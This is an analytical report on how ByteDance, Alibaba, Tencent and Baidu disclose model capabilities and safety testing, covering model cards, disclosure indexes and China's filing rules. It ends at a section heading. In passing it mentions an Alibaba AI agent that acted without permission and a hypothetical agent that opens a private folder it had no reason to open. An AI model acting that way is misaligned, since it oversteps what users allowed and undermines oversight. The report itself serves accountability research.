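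ByteDance also states in the introduction that Seed2.0 is well behind Claude in coding and clearly behind Gemini in knowledge of obscure facts, and it names two tests as examples of each gap. The first four rows below give the scores for those tests. The last row gives another weakness, which ByteDance does not mention in the introduction.

| Test | What it measures | Seed2.0 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
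|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Evo | Upgrading software from its release notes | 8.5 | 27.1 | 8.9 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Building a whole program from a written description | 27.9 | 43.2 | 34.2 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in 285 subjects | 68.7 | 70.6 | 73.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 36.0 | 48.6 | 72.1 |
| FactScore | Share of facts in long answers that check out | 71.2 | 91.1 | 92.6 |

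ByteDance researchers built NL2Repo-Bench, and Seed2.0 Pro came last on it among the five large models. This makes it harder to argue that ByteDance chose only tests on which its model does well. But Seed2.0 Pro's 11-point lead over the next model on XpertBench, a test of professional tasks, comes from an internal evaluation that outsiders cannot easily repeat.

The FactScore result may matter more to users than any of the admitted gaps. Nearly three in ten of the facts Seed2.0 Pro gave failed verification, compared with fewer than one in ten for each of the large rivals. The cheaper Lite and Mini models scored even lower, at 62.4 and 50.4. ByteDance calls the family's resistance to making things up "competitive", which is hard to reconcile with those scores. Doubao can search the web, so the app may do better than the model alone.

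Other passages don't match the tables either. ByteDance writes that Seed2.0 Pro leads on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, but its table shows 57.7 for Seed2.0 Pro and 63.3 for GPT-5.2. ByteDance also praises the model's gains on SWE-Evo, although the model scored lowest of the five on that test and ByteDance acknowledges a considerable gap in the introduction. Readers short on time can skip the commentary and read the tables.

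Leads of two or three points in the *Seed2.0 Model Card* mean little. Seed2.0 Pro scores 48.5 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, in one table and 52.1 in another, while every rival's score stays the same. ByteDance does not explain the difference, which could come from a second run or different settings. It also left three tasks out of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and adapted the rest to its own software.

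The best information about failures comes from the case studies. ByteDance used language models to look for patterns in the results and found that Seed2.0 Pro's travel plans failed much more often once a trip had more than 15 interlocking constraints. In another case, the model designed a computer simulation of how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, binds to a receptor in the brain. The design was sensible overall, but the model made up details about protein structures and scientific papers. ByteDance calls this a critical weakness and tells users to check such details by hand. A tester could build a useful set of questions from these two cases.

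### What the card leaves out

The card does not give the parameter count, training data or computing used for any Seed2.0 model. ByteDance does state the size of its open model, and NVIDIA's *Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct* repeats the figure of 36 billion parameters. This disclosure adds little, because anyone who downloads the model's weights can count its parameters.

The largest omission is safety. The card has no results on whether the model refuses harmful requests, how easily users can get around its refusals or whether it could help someone make a weapon. It describes no filters or monitoring and names no outside safety testers. The word "safety" appears only in passages about software that runs several tasks at once.

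ByteDance does report abilities that a safety team would want to examine. In one case study, Seed2.0 broke a simplified cipher after receiving 32 pairs of original and encrypted messages. The cipher used four secret keys, each made from a 20-bit number, so there were 2⁸⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try. The model instead worked forwards from the original messages with every possible first key and backwards from the encrypted ones with every possible last key, then looked for results that matched in the middle. The attack took about 2²¹ (two million) steps and finished in 22.6 seconds.

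The designers of the exercise had weakened the cipher on purpose, so the result does not show that Seed2.0 threatens real encryption. But ByteDance presents it purely as a coding success, without saying whether the model would try the same thing on a real system or refuse a user whose intentions were plainly criminal. In one of the biology cases, ByteDance judges the model's plan for an experiment on mouse brain cells to be better than it would expect from a typical PhD student. OpenAI and Anthropic treat this level of skill as a reason to test whether their models could help with biological weapons, and they publish at least some of the results, but the Seed2.0 card reports no such test.

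### A card can go out of date before people read it

ByteDance linked to a model card when it launched Seed2.0 in February. It posted the *Seed2.0 Model Card* to a public archive of research papers on 30 June, a week after Seed 2.1 came out. The archived version still gives February as the access date for its web sources.

ByteDance Seed says on its product page that it upgraded Seed2.0 Lite at the end of April so that one model could process audio as well as text, images and video. The June card does not mention the upgrade. Someone who tested Seed2.0 Lite in July and compared the results with the card would have been comparing two different models with the same name.

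A short change log would fix this if it listed the date of each update, the models affected and the published scores that still apply. Until ByteDance keeps one, testers should treat the card's scores as describing the February models.

### Alibaba's thinner documents

Alibaba used to publish much more about its flagships. Its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gave the size and architecture of each model in the series, reported 36 trillion tokens of training text in 119 languages and dialects, and described each later stage of training.

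Recent flagship models have come with much less documentation. Qwen3.7-Max had no technical report when it launched in spring 2026, according to LabIndex, a website that tracks AI models. Alibaba had also not yet published a report or model card for Qwen3.8-Max, one of the world's largest open-weight models, when *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* appeared. Anyone with enough chips could run the model, but the article lists its training data, training methods and knowledge cutoff as undisclosed.

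Because Alibaba has not disclosed how many tokens it trained Qwen3.8-Max on, outsiders can't reliably estimate how much computing the training took. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters per token, so training it on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with Qwen3, would take about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Training it on 15 trillion would take a little under 10²⁵. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the model's legal duties could depend on the undisclosed number.

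Alibaba still documents some models well. In the notes to its card for a smaller open model, which Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B* reproduces, it explains how it ran each test. It reports two scores on BrowseComp, which tests a model's ability to find obscure facts on the web. The model scored 69.0 when the software around it dropped only the oldest search results to save space, and 78.6 with a more drastic method that DeepSeek and Moonshot also used. Seed2.0 Pro's published score is 77.3, so whether it ranks above or below the Qwen model depends on which Qwen score a reader uses.

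Alibaba said more about safety when it launched Qwen4-Max than ByteDance does in its entire model card. But Alibaba only described its data filtering and extra safety training, without test results showing how well they worked. A useful follow-up would compare how often the model helped with harmful requests before and after the training.

### Detailed research, little about the product

All four companies publish research, and some of it is very good. That can make them look more transparent about their products than they are.

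*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a branch of the Qwen family that works with speech and video. It can't substitute for a report on Qwen4-Max, and it is unclear whether the consumer Qwen app uses either model. ByteDance's Hugging Face page lists papers on long documents and on new ways of generating text. One of these projects is Artificial Hippocampus Networks, a method for handling long texts, which ByteDance released in versions built on Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models. Researchers can learn a lot about such methods from this work, but very little about Doubao.

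Baidu's case is more complicated because its research describes how it could make the models in its products. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes a single training run that produces a family of models, some with fewer layers and some that use fewer of their sub-networks at a time. Baidu can then choose a smaller, faster model when memory or time is short. This saves computing, but it is another reason an app labelled "ERNIE 5.0" might not run the full model, and the full model's test scores may overstate how well a smaller one performs.

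Tencent publishes more about the timing of its AI work than about the risks. In its announcement of the finished Hy3, Tencent (2026) reports that it rebuilt its training systems in late January, released a preview in April and then the final model, all within six months. A Hugging Face employee, nielsr, later copied the results of eight tests of knowledge, programming and work as an agent from the Hy3 model card. None of these tests covers safety, but the card may still include safety results, since the employee may have copied only the scores that Hugging Face's leaderboards accept.

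Interfaze's *Hy3*, a comparison page by a company with a competing model, lists no guardrail controls for Hy3. Downloadable weights normally come without them, and their absence is not evidence of what filters Tencent uses in its own apps.

Companies have good commercial reasons to publish more about their training methods than about their products' failures. A paper on training methods attracts talented staff and impresses other researchers, while a list of failures mostly helps journalists and competitors. A reader can tell the two kinds of document apart by checking whether a paper names a model that the public can use today, and whether its results come from that model.

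### The safety commitments of December 2024

Chinese companies have promised more openness than this. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of companies and research institutes with close ties to the government, published its AI Safety Commitments, with 17 companies as the first signatories. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek were among them. It is less clear whether ByteDance signed, and readers who need to be sure should check the alliance's own list.

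The signatories promised to set up teams and procedures for managing safety risks and to test their models, including by having people try to make them misbehave. They also agreed to protect data, secure their hardware and software, and support safety research. The most important promise for outside researchers was to disclose their safety measures and explain what their models can and cannot do.

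The wording is loose enough that a company could test a model thoroughly, publish a paragraph about its safety procedures and reasonably claim to have kept its word. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made stronger commitments, agreeing to define which risks would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework. None of the four Chinese platform companies signed those. Alibaba and Tencent therefore did not break their December 2024 promise by not publishing a framework, though this leaves a gap for researchers.

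None of the documents in the first table is a report on how a company has carried out the commitments. Alibaba's statement about Qwen4-Max and Tencent's promise of safety documents for Hy4 both fit the transparency commitment, but each concerns a single model. A proper report would address each commitment in turn and list the models the company tested and the changes it made as a result.

Later industry commitments address the safety of agents, where reporting is needed even more. The maker of an agent such as WorkBuddy should report how often the agent does something the user did not ask for. The Seed2.0 card has more than 30 scores for agents, and nearly all of them measure whether the model finished its task. An agent that finished the task by reading a private folder it had no reason to open could still get full marks.

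### What a missing test report means

ByteDance's model card for Seed2.0 reports no result from testing whether the model would help with biological weapons. A researcher cannot tell from the card whether ByteDance never ran such a test, ran one and kept the result private, or gave the result only to a regulator.

The less often companies publish the tests they run, the less a researcher can conclude from finding none. A researcher who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that ByteDance ran the test should lower that to about 9% after finding nothing, if companies publish 90% of the tests of this kind that they run. If they publish only 30%, the chance should fall only to about 41%. These numbers are invented, but the second case seems closer to the truth in China, where companies have published few such tests, so finding nothing there is weak evidence that nobody ran one.

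ByteDance published a last-place result on its own coding test, so it does not hide every bad result. That is slight evidence against the idea that it is hiding bad results on weapons. But it may have special reasons to withhold weapons results, since they could help an attacker or cause trouble with officials. The card does show that ByteDance had plenty of room for them and chose to include other things.

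Evidence from outside the card could separate the three explanations.

If ByteDance ran no test, former employees might say so, or the company might tell a customer that it has no results to share. If Seed2.0 Pro answered plainly worded requests for dangerous instructions on the first try, that would suggest that either nobody had tested it properly or the company had ignored the findings.

Private tests tend to leave traces. A company may cite a result months later when it launches a new model, acknowledge an outside contractor, or show a report to a large customer under a confidentiality agreement. Job advertisements also provide a little evidence. ByteDance's new safety department, for instance, makes private testing more likely in future, but it is not evidence of what the company did before February 2026.

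Registration with China's internet regulator is good evidence that a company submitted some kind of safety assessment, but it does not show that the assessment covered biological weapons, because the official requirements focus on other matters, such as prohibited content. To support the third explanation, a researcher would need the rules in force at the time, the scope of the filing, or a statement from the company or the regulator.

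The easiest step for a researcher would be to write to ByteDance and request the names and dates of any misuse tests it ran on Seed2.0 Pro, along with the exact model version tested, without asking for the results. The names would be of little help to an attacker, so ByteDance would find it harder to justify a refusal on security grounds. If it replied that the results are confidential, that would at least suggest that results exist.

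## Comparing companies with disclosure indexes

A gap in one company's documents is easier to interpret when a reader knows what other companies publish. The people who run disclosure indexes make this comparison possible by scoring every company's public documents on the same questions.

Two large indexes cover Alibaba, but neither covers ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that many products can be built on. For the AI Safety Index, experts grade companies' safety practices.

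### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index awards points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) has 100 indicators, each worth one point, with no partial credit. They are divided into three domains. "Upstream" indicators cover what went into building a model, such as data and computing. "Model" indicators cover its properties, tests and release, and "downstream" indicators cover its use and the company's policies. Each indicator has a question, notes on what counts as an answer and an invented example of an answer that would pass.

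The scoring can be strict. The *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that hosts the index, records that Alibaba named all 119 languages and dialects that its Qwen3 models support. Alibaba still failed the languages indicator because it did not say how much of the training text was in each one.

The index team contacted 23 companies, and seven, including Google, OpenAI and IBM, agreed to write reports on themselves. The team used public sources to write reports on six others, including Alibaba and DeepSeek (Stanford CRFM, 2025). A Chinese-speaking team member handled non-English documents, and an AI agent ran a parallel search. Two people then scored every indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion.

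Alibaba scored 26 and DeepSeek 32. The 13 companies averaged 40.69, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history.

Scores seem to depend heavily on who wrote the report. The seven companies that wrote their own had an average published score of about 54 points, compared with about 25 for the other six. Open companies are probably more willing to take part, which would explain some of the gap, but a company that writes its own report can also use it to publish new information. All 13 companies saw their draft scores and could respond. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average before publication, and by 19 for AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer.

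Alibaba's score of 26 therefore reflects what a diligent search team could find, and the search was imperfect. The AI agent found information about Alibaba that the human team had missed on 16 indicators, and the human team found information that the agent had missed on another 16.

### Where Alibaba gained and lost points

Adding up the scores in Alibaba's report by domain gives the following result.

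| Domain | Alibaba | Average of 13 companies | Areas where Alibaba scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 6 of 34 | 9.2 | Data processing; cost and staffing |
| Model | 12 of 30 | 13.8 | Risks; measures to reduce them |
| Downstream | 8 of 36 | 17.8 | Amount and type of use; impact; monitoring after release |

About two-thirds of Alibaba's shortfall against the average comes from the downstream domain. Alibaba scored close to average on the model itself, where it earned points for its architecture, open weights and capability tests. It earned no points on the ten indicators for risks and measures to reduce them. These indicators cover, for example, which risks the developer considered, how the model did on tests for them, and whether anyone outside the company tested it before release.

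Some of the disclosures that earned Alibaba points are useful to testers. It publishes a policy for retiring old models, in which it promises three months' notice for main models but only 30 days for dated snapshots. A researcher might therefore have just a month to repeat a test on a snapshot such as Qwen3.8-Max-0902. Alibaba emails the notice only to customers who have used the model in the previous three months, so someone who finished testing in spring could miss an announcement in autumn.

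The index scored Qwen3, Alibaba's flagship model in May 2025, which came with a detailed technical report. Alibaba earned 10 of its 26 points from that report and two more from the downloadable weights and their configuration file. Qwen4-Max has closed weights, and a search found no technical report for it. If Alibaba lost those 12 points and kept the rest, Qwen4-Max would score 14, the same as the two lowest-scoring companies in the index. This is a rough guess, since Alibaba could earn some of the points back through other documents.

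### Two indicators worked through

Indicator 16 covers how much data the developer used to train the model. To pass, a company must give the amount in suitable units, such as tokens or images, to at least one significant figure, and exclude data it collected but didn't train on. Alibaba got the point for its Qwen3 technical report, which gives a total of 36 trillion tokens, with more than 30 trillion in the first training stage, about 5 trillion in the second and hundreds of billions in the third.

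To meet Indicator 21, a company must disclose how many calculations the final training run took, again to one significant figure, and explain how it measured or estimated them. Alibaba's report gives the number of tokens but not the number of calculations, so the company failed this indicator.

An outsider can partly fill this gap with an estimate. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²⁴, calculations. That is roughly half the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The estimate leaves out the later stages of training, which the indicator includes, but it is probably close enough for most purposes. Alibaba could have passed the indicator by publishing a similar estimate.

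Other decisions depended more on the scorers' judgement. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek two points for describing how and why it processes its training data. DeepSeek had said in general terms that it filters out hate speech, pornography, spam and personal information. Alibaba had described a system that labelled over 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety to improve how it filtered and mixed them, but it got neither point because the scorers found its description of the methods and purposes too vague. Another pair of scorers might have decided differently, and those two points make up a third of the gap between the companies.

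### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more openly on judgement. The Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom make public.

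Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

Alibaba Cloud, which develops Qwen, scored 0.87 out of 4.3, a D-. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+. Z.ai scored 0.88, almost the same as Alibaba Cloud, and DeepSeek's 0.47 was a failing grade.

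| Domain | Alibaba Cloud | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | No published tests for dangerous capabilities; no known outside testing before release; no public bug bounty |
| Current harms | C- | Good results on safety benchmarks; an incident that it handled well |
| Safety frameworks | D- | No framework, but some credit for its safety teams and the commitments it signed |
| Existential safety | F | Little sign of a strategy for controlling much more powerful AI |
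| Governance and accountability | D- | No published whistleblower policy; reviewers cited retaliation against a sexual assault whistleblower |
| Information sharing | D | No published system prompt or description of how its models should behave |

The grading sheets show that the reviewers had little information on risk assessment. The sheets list five kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or misalignment, and manipulation. The entry for Alibaba's model is "Not Mentioned" under all five. The sheets also contain no information about how Alibaba tried to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

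Alibaba was no different from its competitors on two of the six indicators in this domain. None of the nine companies had commissioned an independent review of its own safety tests, and none had run a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helps people cause harm.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, which gave companies a chance to clarify whether a missing test report meant that no testing had been done. Z.ai stated in its response that it had not commissioned any outside testing before release, though it still received an F for risk assessment. Researchers can only guess whether Alibaba commissioned any.

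### The credit for disclosing misalignment

The reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about misalignment, a model's tendency to act in ways its developers or users did not intend. This seems to contradict the "Not Mentioned" entry under scheming and misalignment.

The praise comes from the current harms domain, which covers how models have actually behaved, including publicly reported incidents. Risk assessment covers the tests a company runs on its current flagship model. For Alibaba, the Future of Life Institute describes an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Reviewers thought the company had handled it properly, and they may have had this incident in mind when they praised its openness.

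If so, both entries can be right. A company can openly report one agent's bad behaviour without publishing any systematic tests for such behaviour in its flagship. The incident is still useful to outside researchers because it suggests a specific failure to look for in Alibaba's newer agents.

Because of the June cut-off, the grades also do not reflect Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen4-Max, or Alibaba's November statement about extra safety training.

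### Why ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are missing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index considers companies with prominent models and tries to cover different regions and types of company and model. The team contacted 23 companies, including Baidu, which declined to take part, as did Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies' reasons for declining ranged from not seeing themselves as AI developers to being too busy, but Wan and colleagues do not say which company gave which reason.

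Refusing did not automatically exclude a company, since the team could have written a report on Baidu from public sources, as it did for Alibaba. The team chose Alibaba and DeepSeek as the leading Chinese developers. The paper does not name ByteDance or Tencent. It names nine of the ten companies that the team contacted but did not score, so the team may have contacted ByteDance or Tencent, but not both.

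The AI Safety Index selects companies mainly by how capable their models are. The Institute used Arena's user-voted rankings from 11 April 2026. It also considered whether companies were still investing in advanced models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten.

Neither index selects companies by their number of users. Doubao, China's most used assistant, has no grade in either index, while Mistral, a much smaller French company, has one in both. A company's absence is therefore not evidence that it is secretive or unsafe, or that it would have scored better than Alibaba.

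Researchers can apply the published indicators to ByteDance. Based on its model card alone, Seed2.0 would pass the indicator on capability tests and fail those on data size, training compute and risk tests. Researchers would also need to check company websites, code repositories and reports to regulators, as the index team did before giving a zero. An unofficial score would be most useful for finding gaps to ask ByteDance about. Comparing it with Alibaba's score of 26 would be unfair unless two people had scored ByteDance and the company had had a chance to correct them.

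### A third method: checking one open model

The European Open Source AI Index looks at individual models and records which parts of each the developer has released. It covers ByteDance through the company's open model Seed-OSS-36B.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Seed-OSS* (2026) confirms that anyone can download two versions of ByteDance's model, the base version and the one trained to follow instructions. The model has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. But ByteDance has named no data sources for either version, and its code repository contains only the software for running the model, not for training it. The model card mostly covers the architecture and how to use the model.

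The card also included a promise of a technical report "soon". The model came out in 2025 (the index's date of August 2024 appears to be a mistake), and the index still listed no report as of its last content update in March 2026.

People can therefore run and modify Seed-OSS, but nobody could rebuild it. ByteDance's score on weights and architecture would also depend heavily on which model an index assessed, since Seed-OSS would do well and Seed2.0 Pro badly.

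### Do the indexes reward Western habits?

American AI companies often publish voluntary safety policies, while Chinese companies deal more with regulators and standards bodies. Critics can therefore object that an index based on public documents penalizes Chinese companies for working in a different system.

The Institute accepts that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government expects different things of them. For each domain, it gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, from binding national laws to draft standards and policy guidance, and explained how much force each kind has. A recommended standard, for example, carries no penalty of its own, but companies tend to follow it because regulators consult it when they enforce binding rules. The Institute let the reviewers decide what allowance to make.

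It is hard to tell whether the summaries changed any grades, because the Institute did not collect grades from reviewers who had not seen them. The Institute says that Alibaba's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" rather than leadership by the company. If anything, this suggests that the summaries helped Alibaba. The Institute could test this by giving the summaries to only half the panel next time.

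The objection is strongest for the information-sharing domain. Five of its ten indicators record whether a company has joined or endorsed something: a G7 reporting scheme, the EU's code of practice for AI, the Seoul commitments, the Institute's own survey, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU, so Alibaba has less reason to join their schemes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is fairer on this point and gave Alibaba credit for joining the Chinese industry's safety commitments.

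The objection is much weaker for risk assessment. In its summary, the Institute found no binding national rule or national standard in China that explicitly covers the risks of the most advanced models. Alibaba could still have told officials about tests for biological weapons risks, but there is no particular reason to assume it did. Alibaba already publishes long tables of capability scores for many of its models, and could publish safety scores beside them.

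Some Western companies also score badly. The AI Safety Index gives xAI and Mistral failing grades and ranks both below Alibaba. On the transparency index, DeepSeek ranks just above Meta, while xAI and Midjourney, both American, share last place. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that US companies score higher on average, mostly because they disclose more about how people use their models. But the index includes only four companies from outside the United States, one of them Israeli and one French, so the comparison is weak evidence about Chinese companies.

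A bias towards Western schemes may well explain part of Alibaba's D for information sharing. It does not explain the F for risk assessment.

### A disclosure score is not a safety score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies reveal, and sometimes gives a point for revealing something bad. A company passes the indicator on whistleblowers if it either publishes a policy for protecting them or states that it has none. The same rule applies to rewards for reporting flaws, procedures for disclosing them, and legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. Alibaba failed all four indicators. If it has none of these policies, it could raise its score from 26 to 30 by saying so, without making users any safer.

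Alibaba earned some of its points for publishing clear rules that make outside testing harder. It passed the indicator on permitted and prohibited uses partly because the terms for Qwen Chat, its chatbot website, are detailed. Those terms forbid users to collect answers automatically, "jailbreak" the service (trick it into ignoring its safety rules) or probe its security. A safety researcher might need to do all of these, and one who follows the terms will learn much less about the chatbot.

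The AI Safety Index grades both disclosure and safety, so its grades are harder to read as measures of transparency. Alibaba's best grade, a C- for current harms, depends least on what the company publishes, because it draws on safety benchmarks from Stanford and other outside groups. Its F for risk assessment depends almost entirely on published documents. xAI, by contrast, published some safety tests and got a D- for risk assessment, but failed on current harms after its Grok chatbot reportedly produced sexual images of real people, including children.

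The Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety work, but its grading scale combines the two. An F for risk assessment means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". As far as the public record shows, the first half is true of Alibaba. Establishing the second half would require testing the models.

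## Using Chinese official records and state-backed tests

The disclosure indexes grade companies mainly on what they tell the public. Chinese platform companies also give government officials documents that the index teams cannot read, and officials test new AI services before the public can use them. A small part of this process leaves a public record.

### What a company submits before launch

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the government issued in July 2023. They cover public generative AI services in mainland China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. Regulators have since added a more demanding procedure, the generative AI filing.

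In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise used official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 to piece together the steps a company such as Tencent would take to launch a new AI assistant.

Tencent would probably start with the algorithm filing, which dates from 2022 and was designed for recommendation systems. It would use an online system to give the Cyberspace Administration of China the company's name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. Lawyers described this step as largely a formality. An online registry shows the basic details but not the self-assessment. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) studied the registry's user manual but could not tell what the self-assessment had to contain or how the regulator defined security.

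For the security assessment, Tencent would test the assistant and write a report on the results. It could hire an outside firm to do the testing, but hardly any company did so in 2024, according to industry insiders cited by Bit Wise in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

The report then becomes part of the generative AI filing, which Tencent would submit through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Tencent would attach its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It would also create accounts for officials, who test the assistant themselves or, according to some lawyers, pay outside agencies to do it. If the officials are not satisfied, Tencent would have to adjust the model and try again, possibly several times. The national regulator publishes the names of services that are approved, but not of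 those still applying.

| Procedure | Who receives it | What the company hands over | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration, through an online system | Details of the company, service and algorithm; a self-assessment | Basic details |
| Security assessment | Provincial office, as part of the generative AI filing | A report on the company's own tests | Nothing |
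| Generative AI filing | Provincial office, then the national regulator | The assessment report, user agreement, labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts | An entry on a list; a filing number in the app |

Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports that many companies only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews fit Sheehan's account better, at least for public chatbots. But the lawyers interviewed contradicted one another on some points, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents. The procedure may also have changed since 2024.

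### What happens after launch

Once a service is running, companies must keep moderating content, protecting users and labelling AI-generated material. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms behind the service.

Under a national standard, companies should also repeat their own safety assessment after an "important" update to a model, but the standard does not define "important". Outsiders cannot tell which of the weekly updates to ByteDance's Evolving model, if any, the company considers important enough to require a new assessment.

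The rules probably do not cover Alibaba's Virginia endpoint for Qwen4-Max, and Zhao notes that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service under them. Chinese officials may therefore not have tested the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max.

### What the registry entry for Qwen reveals

By 31 October 2026, the national list had 1,245 generative AI services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions through a simpler procedure for products that call a model already on the list. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

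China's official records show who built a model, where and when, and each filing has a number. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records up to November 2025 and found one entry for the entire Qwen family, with no separate entries for Qwen3, Qwen3-Coder or the other Qwen models released that year.

| Part of the entry | What an outsider learns | What stays unknown |
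|---|---|---|
| Model name | Officials accepted a service built on Qwen | Which version they tested |
| Company | Who answers to the regulator for it | Who ran the company's own tests |
| Place | Which provincial office handled the filing | Whether that office tested the service itself |
| Date | The service had been accepted by then | How many attempts it took |
| Filing number | Which apps say they use Qwen | Which Qwen model answers a given request |

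Qian estimates that reviewing a newly developed model usually takes two to five months, so the version of Qwen that officials tested may already have been old by its listing date.

The filing list contains almost no information about later versions of a model. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, only one service on the whole list changed its filing details in September and October 2026. In those two months, Alibaba released an upgraded Qwen3.8-Max, and ByteDance was due to update its Evolving model about eight times. The companies may have sent officials new assessments privately, but a filing from an earlier year is very weak evidence about the model running today.

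The filing number is more useful. Apps must show the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. If a small company's homework app displays Qwen's number, a tester knows the app is supposed to use a Qwen model. Yuanbao's notice could show whether the app now uses Hunyuan or DeepSeek, but it will not give the version.

The older algorithm registry is better for finding products to test. Baidu filed ERNIE there twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for the products it sells to businesses. Qian also identifies AI services inside Alibaba's shopping, food delivery and workplace apps, and inside ByteDance's Douyin and its workplace app, Lark. Researchers who test only Doubao and the Qwen assistant miss all of these.

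The number of filings is a poor measure of how advanced a company or city is. Dozens of Chinese cities reward companies for each filing, usually with 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000), so some companies may be filing models partly for the money.

### What the national standard tests

The regulator does not publish the questions its officials ask chatbots. The closest public guide is the national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published it in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, but ByteDance and Tencent are not listed as drafters.

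The standard is recommended rather than binding, but it is meant to support the filing process. It lists 31 kinds of risk in training data and model answers.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
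| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical or financial answers | 20 |

A company needs at least 2,000 questions and must update them every month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company can choose how to distribute the other 870. To pass, it needs at least 90% of the sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks.

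The 90% threshold is less strict than it sounds. If a company used all 2,000 questions and gave one risk the minimum of 50, that risk would make up only 2.5% of the test, so the model could fail every question about it and still pass overall. But the threshold applies to the model's answers before any filter removes the bad ones, so users should see fewer failures than occur in the test.

The standard also requires a company to have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. This is meant to stop developers from making a chatbot safe by having it avoid every potentially sensitive subject. The 2024 draft required the model to refuse more than 95% of the questions in the first set. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advised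 its customers to aim for 97% and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 general questions, because provincial officials often demanded more than the draft required.

Some of the standard's requirements for training data would interest people who compile disclosure indexes. Companies must record where their data came from, reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and manually check at least 4,000 items of each type of data. If ByteDance follows the standard, it has records of where Seed2.0's training data came from and could publish a summary.

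The standard also calls for some public disclosure. Apps should disclose the service's limitations, summary information about its models and algorithms, and what personal information it collects. API providers should put the same information in their documentation. A researcher who finds none of this in Doubao or Yuanbao can cite a rule that the industry helped write. However, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

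### How far the tests reach dangerous capabilities

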